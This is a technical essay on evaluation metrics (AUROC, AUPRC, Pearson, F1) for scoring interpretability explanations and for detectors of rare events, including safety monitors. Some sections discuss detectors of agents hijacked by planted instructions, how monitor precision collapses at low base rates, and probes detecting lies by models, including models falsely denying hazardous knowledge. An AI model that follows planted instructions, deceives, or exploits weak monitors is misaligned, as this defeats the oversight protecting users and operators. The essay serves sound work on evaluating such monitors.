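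Recall fails the extra-labels test because adding labels can never lower it. Precision fails the missing-labels test because deleting correct labels at random leaves the share of remaining labels that are correct about the same. Most of the other failures depend on how often the unit fires. For a simulated unit with frequency π, Oikarinen and colleagues show that doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by π/(2(1 − π)). The drop is 0.056 at a frequency of 10%, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%, while F1 falls by a third at every frequency. Spearman's coefficient fails both tests, and it also has the low ceiling derived in the previous section for targets whose inactive cases differ only by noise.

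The real units follow the same pattern. In the extra-labels test, AUROC fell for at least 90% of units in the two bird-image settings, where each concept appears in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 30% of the output units of a model trained on ImageNet, a photo dataset where each class makes up about 0.1% of the images. A metric that works on common features can therefore fail on SAE features, which often fire on fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

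One objection to testing with random labels is that real explanations are rarely wrong at random. For example, "animals" is too broad an explanation for a dog unit, and the inputs it adds form a coherent group. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by replacing the random labels with real broader and narrower categories. Scores on the main passing metrics still fell for over 90% of units in each test. In the extra-labels test, AUROC fell for 52% of units, up from 17% with random labels, but this was still far below the pass mark.

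In the missing-labels test, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of the scene classifier's output units, a weakness that isn't visible in their averages. The threshold may be the cause. F1 needs a yes/no target, which requires a cutoff for which activations count as firing, and Oikarinen and colleagues counted a chosen top fraction of inputs. If that fraction is much smaller than the share of inputs with the concept, halving the labels roughly halves both the correct predictions and the total predictions, so F1 barely changes. This is less of a problem for SAE features, where zero is a natural threshold.

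### Ranking explanations of known units

The last column of the table comes from a more practical test, which relies on the fact that a classifier's output unit has a known meaning, the class it predicts. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation, then used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones. They averaged the results over ten settings.

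Pearson came first with 0.88, ahead of cosine and AUPRC, while Spearman was last with 0.09. The order broadly agrees with the two tests, but precision fails both and still comes within about 0.01 of F1. Even a bad metric can reject an explanation that is about something else entirely, but it has trouble with one that is nearly right. When the candidates for the ImageNet units were only the 1,000 classes, recall, precision, accuracy and F1 all scored 0.999. After the researchers added 400 broader categories, both as units and as candidate explanations, recall dropped to 0.08 and AUROC to 0.71, while F1 scored 0.88 and Pearson 0.94.

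Pearson's lead also depends on clean labels. When the labels in those two ImageNet tests came from another image model instead of the ground truth, AUPRC came first, scoring 0.99 against Pearson's 0.97 on the plain classes and 0.75 against 0.70 with the broader categories. Labels from a model are closer to ordinary practice, in which a language model decides where an explanation applies.

### Sampling from the top activations

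Pearson passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample. Bills and colleagues often could not use a random sample, because a neuron that fires rarely may not fire at all in a small one. So they also reported "top-and-random" scores, for which about half the texts had the highest activations and half were random. Later work on SAEs often did the same.

This kind of sampling makes correlation fail the extra-labels test. If we score the too-broad explanation on ten tokens where the feature fires and ten random ones, each random token has a 1% chance of being one of the ten false alarms. About 90% of the time, the sample contains no false alarms and the correlation is 1. With one false alarm it is still 0.90, compared with 0.70 on all 1,000 tokens. The correlation is higher in the sample because the share of firing tokens rises from 1% to about half, and the previous section showed that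 phi rises with the base rate when recall and FPR stay fixed.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of top-and-random sampling, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For simulated units that fire 0.1% of the time, doubling the labels lowered Pearson's rescaled score by 0.147 under random sampling but by only 0.0002 under top-and-random sampling. On the units with known concepts, top-and-random sampling lowered Pearson's result from 0.88 to 0.66, below that of recall.

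In an earlier study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that poor explanations can score highly. They took 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 with Bills and colleagues' method. They tested for false alarms by writing sentences that contained what the explanation described, and for misses by searching a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron fired. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. F1 correlated at −0.1 with the original score, although some of that weakness is expected because every original score was between 0.8 and 1.

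They give a reason similar to the calculation above. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used five texts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts mentions it is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

The low recall may have another cause. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, but the explanations came from each neuron's strongest activations. Some of the misses were probably weak activations, which barely affect a Pearson correlation.

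Detection and fuzzing avoid only part of the problem. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that made it fire, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and 100 that did not. This covers weak activations well, but half the texts still contain a firing. If we treat the tokens of the worked example as texts, the too-broad explanation would wrongly flag about one of the 100 inactive texts. Its accuracy would be 0.995 and its precision on this sample 0.99, although its precision on ordinary text is 0.50.

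The first of two remedies is to keep the enriched sample and weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If half the sample comes from the 1% of tokens on which the feature fires and half from the other 99%, each inactive token counts 99 times as much as an active one. This removes the bias, but the result then depends heavily on a few false alarms. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses a related technique, importance sampling, to make human ratings cheaper.

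The other remedy is to look for harder counterexamples. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and proposes texts that activate similar features. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't", these might include other uses of "stop". Such texts reveal false alarms quickly, but they are harder than ordinary text, so an FPR measured on them cannot be used to calculate precision on ordinary text. Judges may also struggle with them. When EleutherAI marked the wrong tokens on purpose, its fuzzing judge largely failed to notice.

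### Weak activations escape the missing-labels test

The missing-labels test deletes labels at random, so strong and weak activations are equally likely to lose their labels. The test therefore cannot detect that a metric is insensitive to weak activations, as Pearson correlation is when the target is heavy-tailed.

An explanation that correctly labels all ten active tokens of the earlier feature (one activation of 50, nine of 1 and 990 zeros) has a Pearson's r of 0.371. Deleting half the labels at random removes the strongest token's label half the time, and r falls to about 0.04. The other half of the time, that label remains with fewer weak ones beside it, and r rises to about 0.48. The average is about 0.26, which is below 0.371, so Pearson passes the random-deletion test. But deleting only the nine weak tokens' labels raises r to 0.998, even though the explanation then misses 90% of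 the firings.

The units in the study made this problem hard to see. The simulated units were either on or off. None of the real units were SAE features, and most were output units with activations between 0 and 1, including all the units in the ranking by known concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from other units, and that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

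Real explanations tend to miss weak activations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from a feature's strongest activations were more specific but covered fewer of the weaker ones. This gap doesn't show up if the score also uses only the strongest activations. Explanations written from the whole range covered weak activations better, though some were too vague to be useful.

A version of the test for heavy-tailed features would delete the labels of the weakest half of the activations. F1, IoU and phi would still fall, because they count every firing equally, but Pearson correlation on the raw activations could rise. Pearson correlation's good result in the study therefore supports using it on yes/no or bounded activations, but is much weaker evidence for using it on the raw activations of an SAE.

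### What a correct explanation leaves open

A score can be sound and still give little evidence of whether a feature is worth explaining. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Such a model has learned nothing, so one might expect its features to be impossible to explain.

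In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROC with random weights overlapped with the AUROC with trained weights. The scores were further apart in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, which destroyed the link between tokens and activations.

AUROC fails the extra-labels test, so a stricter metric might separate trained models from random ones better, though probably not completely. Features from the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, so an explanation that names the right word would be correct and have high precision and recall. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, and an SAE can find that pattern. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained models responded to more distinct tokens in later layers, while those in the random models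 stayed simple. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from a randomised model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar after fixing parts of the SAE itself at random values. When a classifier used five SAE features to recognise concepts, these partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones.

Scores for whole SAEs also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. To test its scores, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the real ones. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features to recognise a concept, tracked this measure fairly well. For combinations of features that the SAEs could be expected to learn, the Spearman correlation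 reached 0.87 when the classifier used 16 SAE features.

Two other benchmarks did not reliably track the SAEs' true quality. Targeted probe perturbation removes the SAE features most important for recognising one class and checks whether other classes are unaffected. With ten features removed, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing SAE features can correct a deliberately biased classifier. Its correlation was 0.65 with ten features removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an artificial one that reproduced the known features exactly. On a real language model, with 500 features removed, both scores got worse as training went on.

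Chanin could not check explanation scores against the truth in this way, because the synthetic features have no meaning that words could describe. On a real SAE, repeated scoring with new random choices gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be scoring noise. Training adds more noise than scoring does. Among SAEs that differed in only one design setting, the explanation score varied more with the training seed and the point in training at which Chanin tested the SAE than with the setting.

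## What does a high AUROC say about a detector of rare events?

A detector's recall and false positive rate (FPR) depend on its threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up each time the threshold passes an event's score and right each time it passes a non-event's score, until the detector flags everything at (1, 1). Suppose three events score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five non-events score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three events and two of the five non-events, so the curve passes through a recall of 0.67 at an FPR of 0.40. The area under the whole curve is 0.80. This equals the share of pairs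 of one event and one non-event in which the event has the higher score, which here is 12 of 15. A tie would count as half. Random scores give an area of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If each non-event appears 1,000 times instead of once, the curve doesn't move and the AUROC is still 0.80. This is because each axis shows a share of one class, and 40% of the non-events still score 0.5 or more. However, the detector now flags 2,000 non-events along with the same two events, so its precision falls from 0.50 to 0.001. Readers therefore cannot infer a detector's precision from its AUROC. The example monitor's yes/no flags have an AUROC of 0.945, although fewer than 1% of the cases it flags are events.

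### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge what a positive result means without considering how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this idea to software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

Axelsson considered a small office network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so about one record in 50,000 is an event. With perfect recall and an FPR of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. Lowering recall to 0.7 would reduce that share only to 58%, whereas keeping perfect recall but raising the FPR to one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is usually the limiting factor, and that several published systems had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times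 too high for this setting.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detection in people. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered better than the polygraph could achieve in practice, and worked out the results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies.

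| Recall | Suspects who fail | Guilty among them | Employees who fail | Spies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,800 | 4,000 | 1,606 | 8 |
| 50% | 2,670 | 2,500 | 345 | 5 |
| 20% | 1,019 | 1,000 | 41 | 2 |

With the threshold set for 80% recall, 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, but only 0.5% of the employees who fail are spies. The strictest threshold reduces the number of loyal employees under suspicion from 1,598 to 39, but it also clears eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council called the choice between these outcomes unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy. It noted that doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests, but usually for conditions that are less rare, and with a more accurate follow-up test for those who test positive. No such follow-up test exists for people who fail a polygraph.

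A better test would raise fewer false alarms per spy caught, but the size of the reduction depends on the threshold. The report's appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives the number of false alarms per spy caught when one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts this number from 452 to 208 at 80% recall, and from 104 to 20 at 20% recall. These figures assume that the scores of truthful and deceptive people follow normal distributions with equal spread. Without that assumption, an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't determine the number of false alarms at any threshold.

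### Only the left edge of the curve matters

Precision depends on the base rate π and on recall divided by FPR, as the formula in the first section shows. On the ROC plot, this ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point. For at least half the flags to be correct, the slope must be at least (1 − π)/π. When half of all cases are events, the required slope is 1, and every point above the diagonal qualifies. At the example monitor's base rate of 0.0001, the required slope is 9,999, and the qualifying points form a thin triangle against the left edge with an area of 0.00005.

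AUROC gives no special weight to very low false positive rates (FPRs). A detector that catches nothing at FPRs below 0.001 and everything at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 0.999. At a base rate of 0.0001, though, its precision would be at most about 9% at any threshold.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also have very different recall at low FPRs. Suppose the scores of non-events follow a standard normal distribution, and the scores of events follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, 1 or 0.5. For each standard deviation, we choose the mean for events that gives an AUROC of 0.95. The table shows the recall of each detector at four FPRs.

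| FPR | Events widely spread (2) | Same spread (1) | Events tightly grouped (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| 0.01% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

At an FPR of 10%, the three detectors perform about equally well. At 0.01%, each would raise about 100 false alarms in the example monitor's million sessions, but the detector with widely spread event scores would catch about 49 of the 100 events, the one with equal spread about 8, and the one with tightly grouped event scores almost certainly none. Performance at the left edge of the ROC curve depends on whether some events score far above nearly all the non-events. For this reason, Axelsson's ROC plots stop at an FPR of 5% for the weaker systems and 0.01% for the stronger ones.

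### Detectors of hijacked agents

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has planted there instead of its user's. Several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of such hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of these detectors. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Guilty examinees were similarly common in polygraph studies of specific incidents. According to the National Research Council, they often made up about half of the examinees and almost always more than a fifth.

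Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. One detector was a logistic regression that used the names of the tools called and simple features such as output length. On the test data, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and an FPR of 0.192. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so its precision was about 0.80. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.0040.

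The calculation assumes that the non-events in deployment resemble those in the test. The test set contained 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions meant to be hard to tell from attacks. Changing this mix changed the precision by a factor of three, with the detector, threshold and attack rate held fixed.

| Non-events | FPR | Precision at 2% attacks |
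|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The test set's mix (27% hard) | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

AUROC has this problem too. It doesn't depend on the number of non-events, but it does depend on what kind they are. If there are several kinds, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by its share of the non-events. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the same regression to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, the AUROC was 0.473, no better than chance. It rose to 0.626 after they added 4,987 failed attacks to the 392 harmless runs, although the detector hadn't improved. The detector gave failed attacks lower scores than harmless runs, which made them easier to distinguish from events, and they now made up most of the non-events.

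A detector can also keep most of its AUROC while its threshold stops separating events from non-events well. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same, but it can push thousands of non-events over a fixed threshold. Abbasi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they hid all tool names at test time to simulate an agent with unfamiliar tools. The regression's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.787, and its FPR rose from 0.192 to 0.657. An operator who monitored only AUROC would have seen a moderate drop and not known that the detector was flagging about two thirds of harmless sessions.

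The study also contains a real example of curves that differ at the left edge. AlignmentCheck is a released monitor in which a language model judges whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With a Llama model, it had a higher AUROC than a logistic regression that used only behavioural features (0.856 against 0.830) and a lower FPR at 80% recall. Abbasi and colleagues also computed average precision, which depends heavily on the strictest thresholds. For a 1% attack rate, the monitor scored 0.048 and the regression 0.098. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore pick the monitor, even though it ranks its most suspicious cases less well.

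Even a near-perfect AUROC may not carry over to new data. A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. Each category of AgentDrift session had its own template, and the detector had largely learned to recognise the templates. AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But if 2% of AgentDojo runs were attacks, its precision under its own decision rule would be 0.096.

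### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

One alternative to AUROC is to choose an FPR in advance and report the recall at that FPR. This shows how the detector performs at a threshold someone might use. Zhang and colleagues did this for their probe, which detects false claims by agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at an FPR of 1% it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

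The probe therefore looks poor, moderate or perfect depending on the FPR limit, which researchers usually choose by convention. There is no deployment-based reason to choose 1%, and the example monitor, whose flags are nearly all false, also has an FPR of 1%. It makes more sense to base the limit on how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If they can read 100 false alarms per million sessions, the limit is 0.01%.

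Measuring such a low FPR takes a very large number of non-events. The text-based detector of Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions, but they calculate that its true FPR could be as high as 0.4%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an FPR of 0.4% would mean a precision of about 2%.

The choice of non-events affects this measure too. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary sessions, but hard negatives trigger the detector about three times as often, as in the hijacking study. If an operator's traffic contains many hard negatives, the detector will flag well over 1% of its harmless sessions. The researcher also has to set the threshold on data outside the test set. Otherwise the test FPR is 1% by construction, and the test provides no evidence that the rate will hold on new data.

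Units can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run but FPR per neutral turn, and their agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, an FPR of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. The true share was probably lower. That threshold missed 81% of the deceptive runs, so every honest run it flagged scored higher than all of those missed runs. If the AUROC compares whole runs, only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive run can be in the wrong order, so the threshold flagged at most about 2.6% of the honest runs in the comparison. An operator who reviews whole runs would need the share of honest runs flagged, which the FPR per turn doesn't provide.

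Partial AUROC, a compromise between a single point and the whole curve, is the area under the part of the curve where the FPR is below some limit. Dividing that area by the limit gives the average recall over that range. This average is less sensitive to one arbitrary threshold, which would be useful for a probe whose recall triples between 1% and 2% FPR.

The limit is still a convention, and partial AUROC still depends on which non-events are in the test. It also gives most of its weight to the upper end of the FPR range. With a limit of 1%, 99% of the range lies above an FPR of 0.01%, so an operator who needs an FPR of 0.01% learns little from it. A common rescaling gives chance performance a score of 0.5 and a perfect detector a score of 1, which turns an average recall of 0.50 below a 1% FPR into a score of 0.75. Two partial AUROCs are therefore comparable only if they use the same limit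 and the same scaling.

### Comparing rankings

AUROC is most useful for comparing how well detectors rank cases when nobody yet knows the base rate or the costs of errors in deployment. The National Research Council chose it to compare polygraph studies that differed in the share of guilty examinees and in how readily examiners called someone deceptive. The percentage of correct results would have reflected these differences as well as the quality of the test. For the hypothetical test with an AUROC of 0.90, the thresholds in the table above give 82%, 73% and 60% correct among suspects, but 84%, 97% and 99.5% among employees, so the best threshold for one group is the worst for the other. The Council could use AUROC to compare laboratory studies (a median of 0.86) with field studies (0.89), although it thought both probably overstated accuracy in ordinary use.

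There is a similar case for AUROC in research on what a model represents internally. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect lies by language models, with AUROC as their main metric. They acknowledged that a deployed lie detector needs strict limits on its FPR, but left those to future work because they aimed to study how models represent lies, not to build a detector for use.

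This is a reasonable choice for that question. They also reported recall at a default threshold, but their results show that recall means little without an FPR. One probe had a recall of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.54 on the same dataset, so it caught every lie but was hardly better than chance at ranking lies above honest answers. Another had a recall of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.31. On a third dataset, in which models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, most probes had AUROCs below 0.2, so they consistently scored lies below honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the models represent these lies in the opposite way to the direct lies in the training data. A threshold-based metric could easily have missed that pattern. Still, a high AUROC in such a study would show only that the information is present, and the probe might be unusable at an FPR of 0.1%.

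AUROC comparisons are also less reliable when detectors produce only a few distinct scores. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), in *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, studied rain forecasts made by running a weather model 50 times and counting the runs that predict an event. For heavy rain, the count is often zero both on days with the event and on days without it, so these days are tied. The points on the ROC curve then cluster in the lower left corner, and a straight line joins the last one to (1, 1). When the base rate is about one in 50, roughly half the curve is missing.

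Ben Bouallègue and Richardson compared two ways of predicting more than 50 mm of rain in a day. One counted the forecast runs that exceeded 50 mm, and the other counted those that exceeded 20 mm. Joining the ROC points with straight lines, which is the usual method and counts ties as half, gave the 20 mm count the larger area under the ROC curve. Fitting a smooth curve to the points put the 50 mm count slightly ahead. They suggest that the right method depends on whether the goal is to measure how useful the forecast is now or how much information it might contain. The same ambiguity can affect the AUROC of a language model that grades outputs on a five-point scale if nearly all outputs get the lowest grade.

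Comparing two detectors' ROC curves is safer than comparing only the areas under them. If one detector's curve is higher at every FPR, that detector is better at any base rate and however the operator weighs missed events against false alarms, provided the test cases resemble those in use. If the curves cross, the better detector depends on where the operator will set the threshold, so the difference in AUROC is not enough to choose between them.

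## Is the precision-recall curve a better summary when events are rare?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. The usual estimate of this area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each event when cases are ranked from highest to lowest score.

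In the previous section's small example, the three events rank first, third and fifth among eight cases. Precision at these events is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.76. If each non-event appears 1,000 times, the last two precisions fall to 2/1,002 and 3/2,003, and average precision drops to 0.33, while AUROC stays at 0.80.

Random scores flag events and non-events at the same rate, so their expected precision equals the base rate at every threshold. The chance level of AUPRC is therefore the base rate, whereas for AUROC it is always 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.05 is far below chance on a balanced test set, but it is 500 times the chance level when one case in 10,000 is an event.

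### The usual argument for it

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) argues that ROC curves can look too optimistic when events are rare, because many extra false alarms may hardly change the false positive rate but greatly lower precision. It gives an example with 20 events and 2,000 non-events in which the ranking with the higher AUROC has the lower AUPRC. One ranking placed over half of the events near the top and had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other had an AUROC of 0.875 but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

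Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found a similar reversal in real data. They tested programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, which encode small regulatory molecules. Of 13,555 candidates, 111 were real. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. MiRFinder was better at the top of the ranking, where a biologist would look first.

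These reversals can happen only when the ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. For a known base rate, the two plots contain the same information, but the areas under their curves weight parts of the ranking differently.

Many researchers nevertheless treat AUPRC as the better metric whenever events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the curve but never said that its area was the better metric. The claim is still common, and *VAE-Inf* (2026)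 and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) both repeat versions of it.

One argument for the precision-recall curve is that AUROC is misleadingly high when events are rare. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that rarity does not inflate AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. McDermott and colleagues point out that when choosing between two detectors, it matters which improvements raise each metric, not how high the scores are.

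### How the two areas weight mistakes

The first theorem of McDermott and colleagues puts both areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen event, and let q(t) be the share of all cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[ FPR(t) / q(t) ]

where E is the average over events and π is the base rate. The second line follows from the definition of precision. Non-events above the threshold make up a share (1 − π)·FPR(t) of all cases, so dividing by q(t) gives the share of flags that are false, and precision is 1 minus that share. AUROC counts every false positive equally. AUPRC divides by q(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for more.

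The second theorem is about correcting single mistakes, meaning non-events ranked directly above events. Swapping the two cases raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. According to the theorem, it raises AUPRC more if they are higher up. For example, suppose ten cases are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, with events at ranks 2, 5 and 9. The precision at these events is 1/2, 2/5 and 3/9, so average precision is 0.411. The events outrank 6, 4 and 1 of the seven non-events, so AUROC is 11/21.

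| Correction | AUROC | Average precision | Events in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.411 | 1 |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 1 |
| Swap ranks 4 and 5 | 0.571 | 0.444 | 2 |
| Swap ranks 8 and 9 | 0.571 | 0.425 | 1 |

Each swap puts one more of the 21 positive-negative pairs in the right order, so AUROC always rises by 1/21. Average precision rises 12 times as much for the top swap as for the bottom one.

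Moving an event from rank r to rank r − 1 raises average precision by the precision at r, divided by (r − 1) and by the number of events. This gain usually shrinks further down the ranking, but it can grow when false alarms fill the top. For example, if ten cases have events only at ranks 6 and 8, moving the event at rank 6 up one place raises average precision by 0.0167, while moving the event at rank 8 up one place raises it by 0.0179. The theorem as stated is therefore too strong, at least for average precision, but it holds whenever precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it does for most useful detectors.

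### Groups with different base rates

The third theorem applies this to data with two groups, one with a much lower base rate. Assume the detector's scores are perfectly calibrated in that group, so that, for example, 2% of its cases scored 0.02 are events. As the group's base rate approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group. This is because calibrated scores in the low-rate group are nearly all low, so its mistakes are near the bottom of the ranking.

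McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake raised AUPRC most, the ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, whereas using AUROC improved both groups about equally. In a more realistic version, they tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking at each step and kept the best. When they selected by AUPRC, the AUROC of the 1% group fell. Each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group contained about one event, although the researchers repeated the simulation on 20 datasets.

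They also trained models on four real datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more strongly as the gap in base rates widened (Spearman's coefficient 0.905). None of these gaps was as large as the fivefold difference in the simulation.

For a safety monitor, the groups might be topics of conversation. Suppose a developer compares versions of a general harm monitor on a million replies, with harms as frequent as in the GPT-5.4 production data. There would be about 1,102 cases of disallowed sexual content and 37 of unsafe help with self-harm. If half of the top 1,000 replies and a tenth of the top 10,000 are events, moving an event up one place raises average precision about 50 times as much at rank 1,000 as at rank 10,000. If most self-harm cases are around rank 10,000, the developer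 will tend to choose versions that improve on sexual content. This isn't inevitable, because a rare harm that is easy to recognise may get the highest scores.

AUROC, like AUPRC, can be high even when a monitor fails on a rare kind of harm. A monitor that ranked every case of sexual content above all harmless replies, but gave self-harm cases random scores, would have an AUROC of 0.984 and an AUPRC of 0.97, because self-harm makes up only 3% of the events. It is safer to compute the metric separately for each kind of harm and look at the worst result.

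### When reviewers read only the top cases

One objection to McDermott and colleagues is that only high-scored mistakes matter. If reviewers can read only 100 sessions a day, mistakes at rank 50,000 don't affect what they find. McDermott and colleagues partly agree. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses do more harm than false positives, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low.

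However, the weights in AUPRC do not depend on how many cases the reviewers can read. Suppose they can read four of the ten cases in the table above. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 raises average precision the most but doesn't help them, since they would read both cases either way. Swapping ranks 4 and 5 lets them find a second event but raises average precision by only a fifth as much. If the reviewers' capacity is known, a better metric is the share of all events that rank among the cases they can read.

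If the limit is on the share of flags that are false, the natural metric is the highest recall that can be reached within that limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses an area metric based on this idea instead of AUROC or AUPRC. The paper criticizes AUPRC for averaging precision over fixed levels of recall, including levels at which the share of false flags would be unacceptable.

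AUPRC is easiest to defend when the review capacity is still unknown but certain to be small, and all events are of one kind. In the hijacked-agent study, for example, average precision adjusted to a 1% attack rate showed a difference at the top of the ranking that AUROC did not. The curve is useful more often than its area, because operators can read from it how much precision they would lose to reach a given recall, provided the test set has the same base rate as actual use.

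### Scores from different test sets

AUPRC values from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. Two detectors simulated by Saito and Rehmsmeier, both with an AUROC of 0.80, illustrate how much AUPRC can change with the base rate. The "early" detector scores some events above nearly all non-events. The "late" detector gives most events fairly high scores, but many non-events score just as high. The AUPRCs below are calculated from the score distributions.

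| Base rate | Early: AUPRC | Early: multiple of chance | Late: AUPRC | Late: multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 9.1% | 0.51 | 5.6 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 26 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 120 | 0.0030 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.056 | 561 | 0.00030 | 3.0 |

The late detector has a higher AUPRC on balanced data than the early one does at a base rate of 9.1%, even though the early one is better at every base rate in the table. Dividing by the chance level doesn't help, because the ratio keeps rising for the early detector and levels off for the late one. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by the chance level, subtracting it, and rescaling the range between chance and 1, but none of these removed the effect of the base rate.

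The method that scores best by AUPRC can also change with how rare events are in the test set. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods that predict missing connections in networks and found that their AUPRC ranking on balanced test sets could differ from their ranking on sets with ten non-events per event.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same problem at a single threshold. In terms of the base rate π,

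F1 = 2·recall / ( recall + 1 + FPR·(1 − π)/π )

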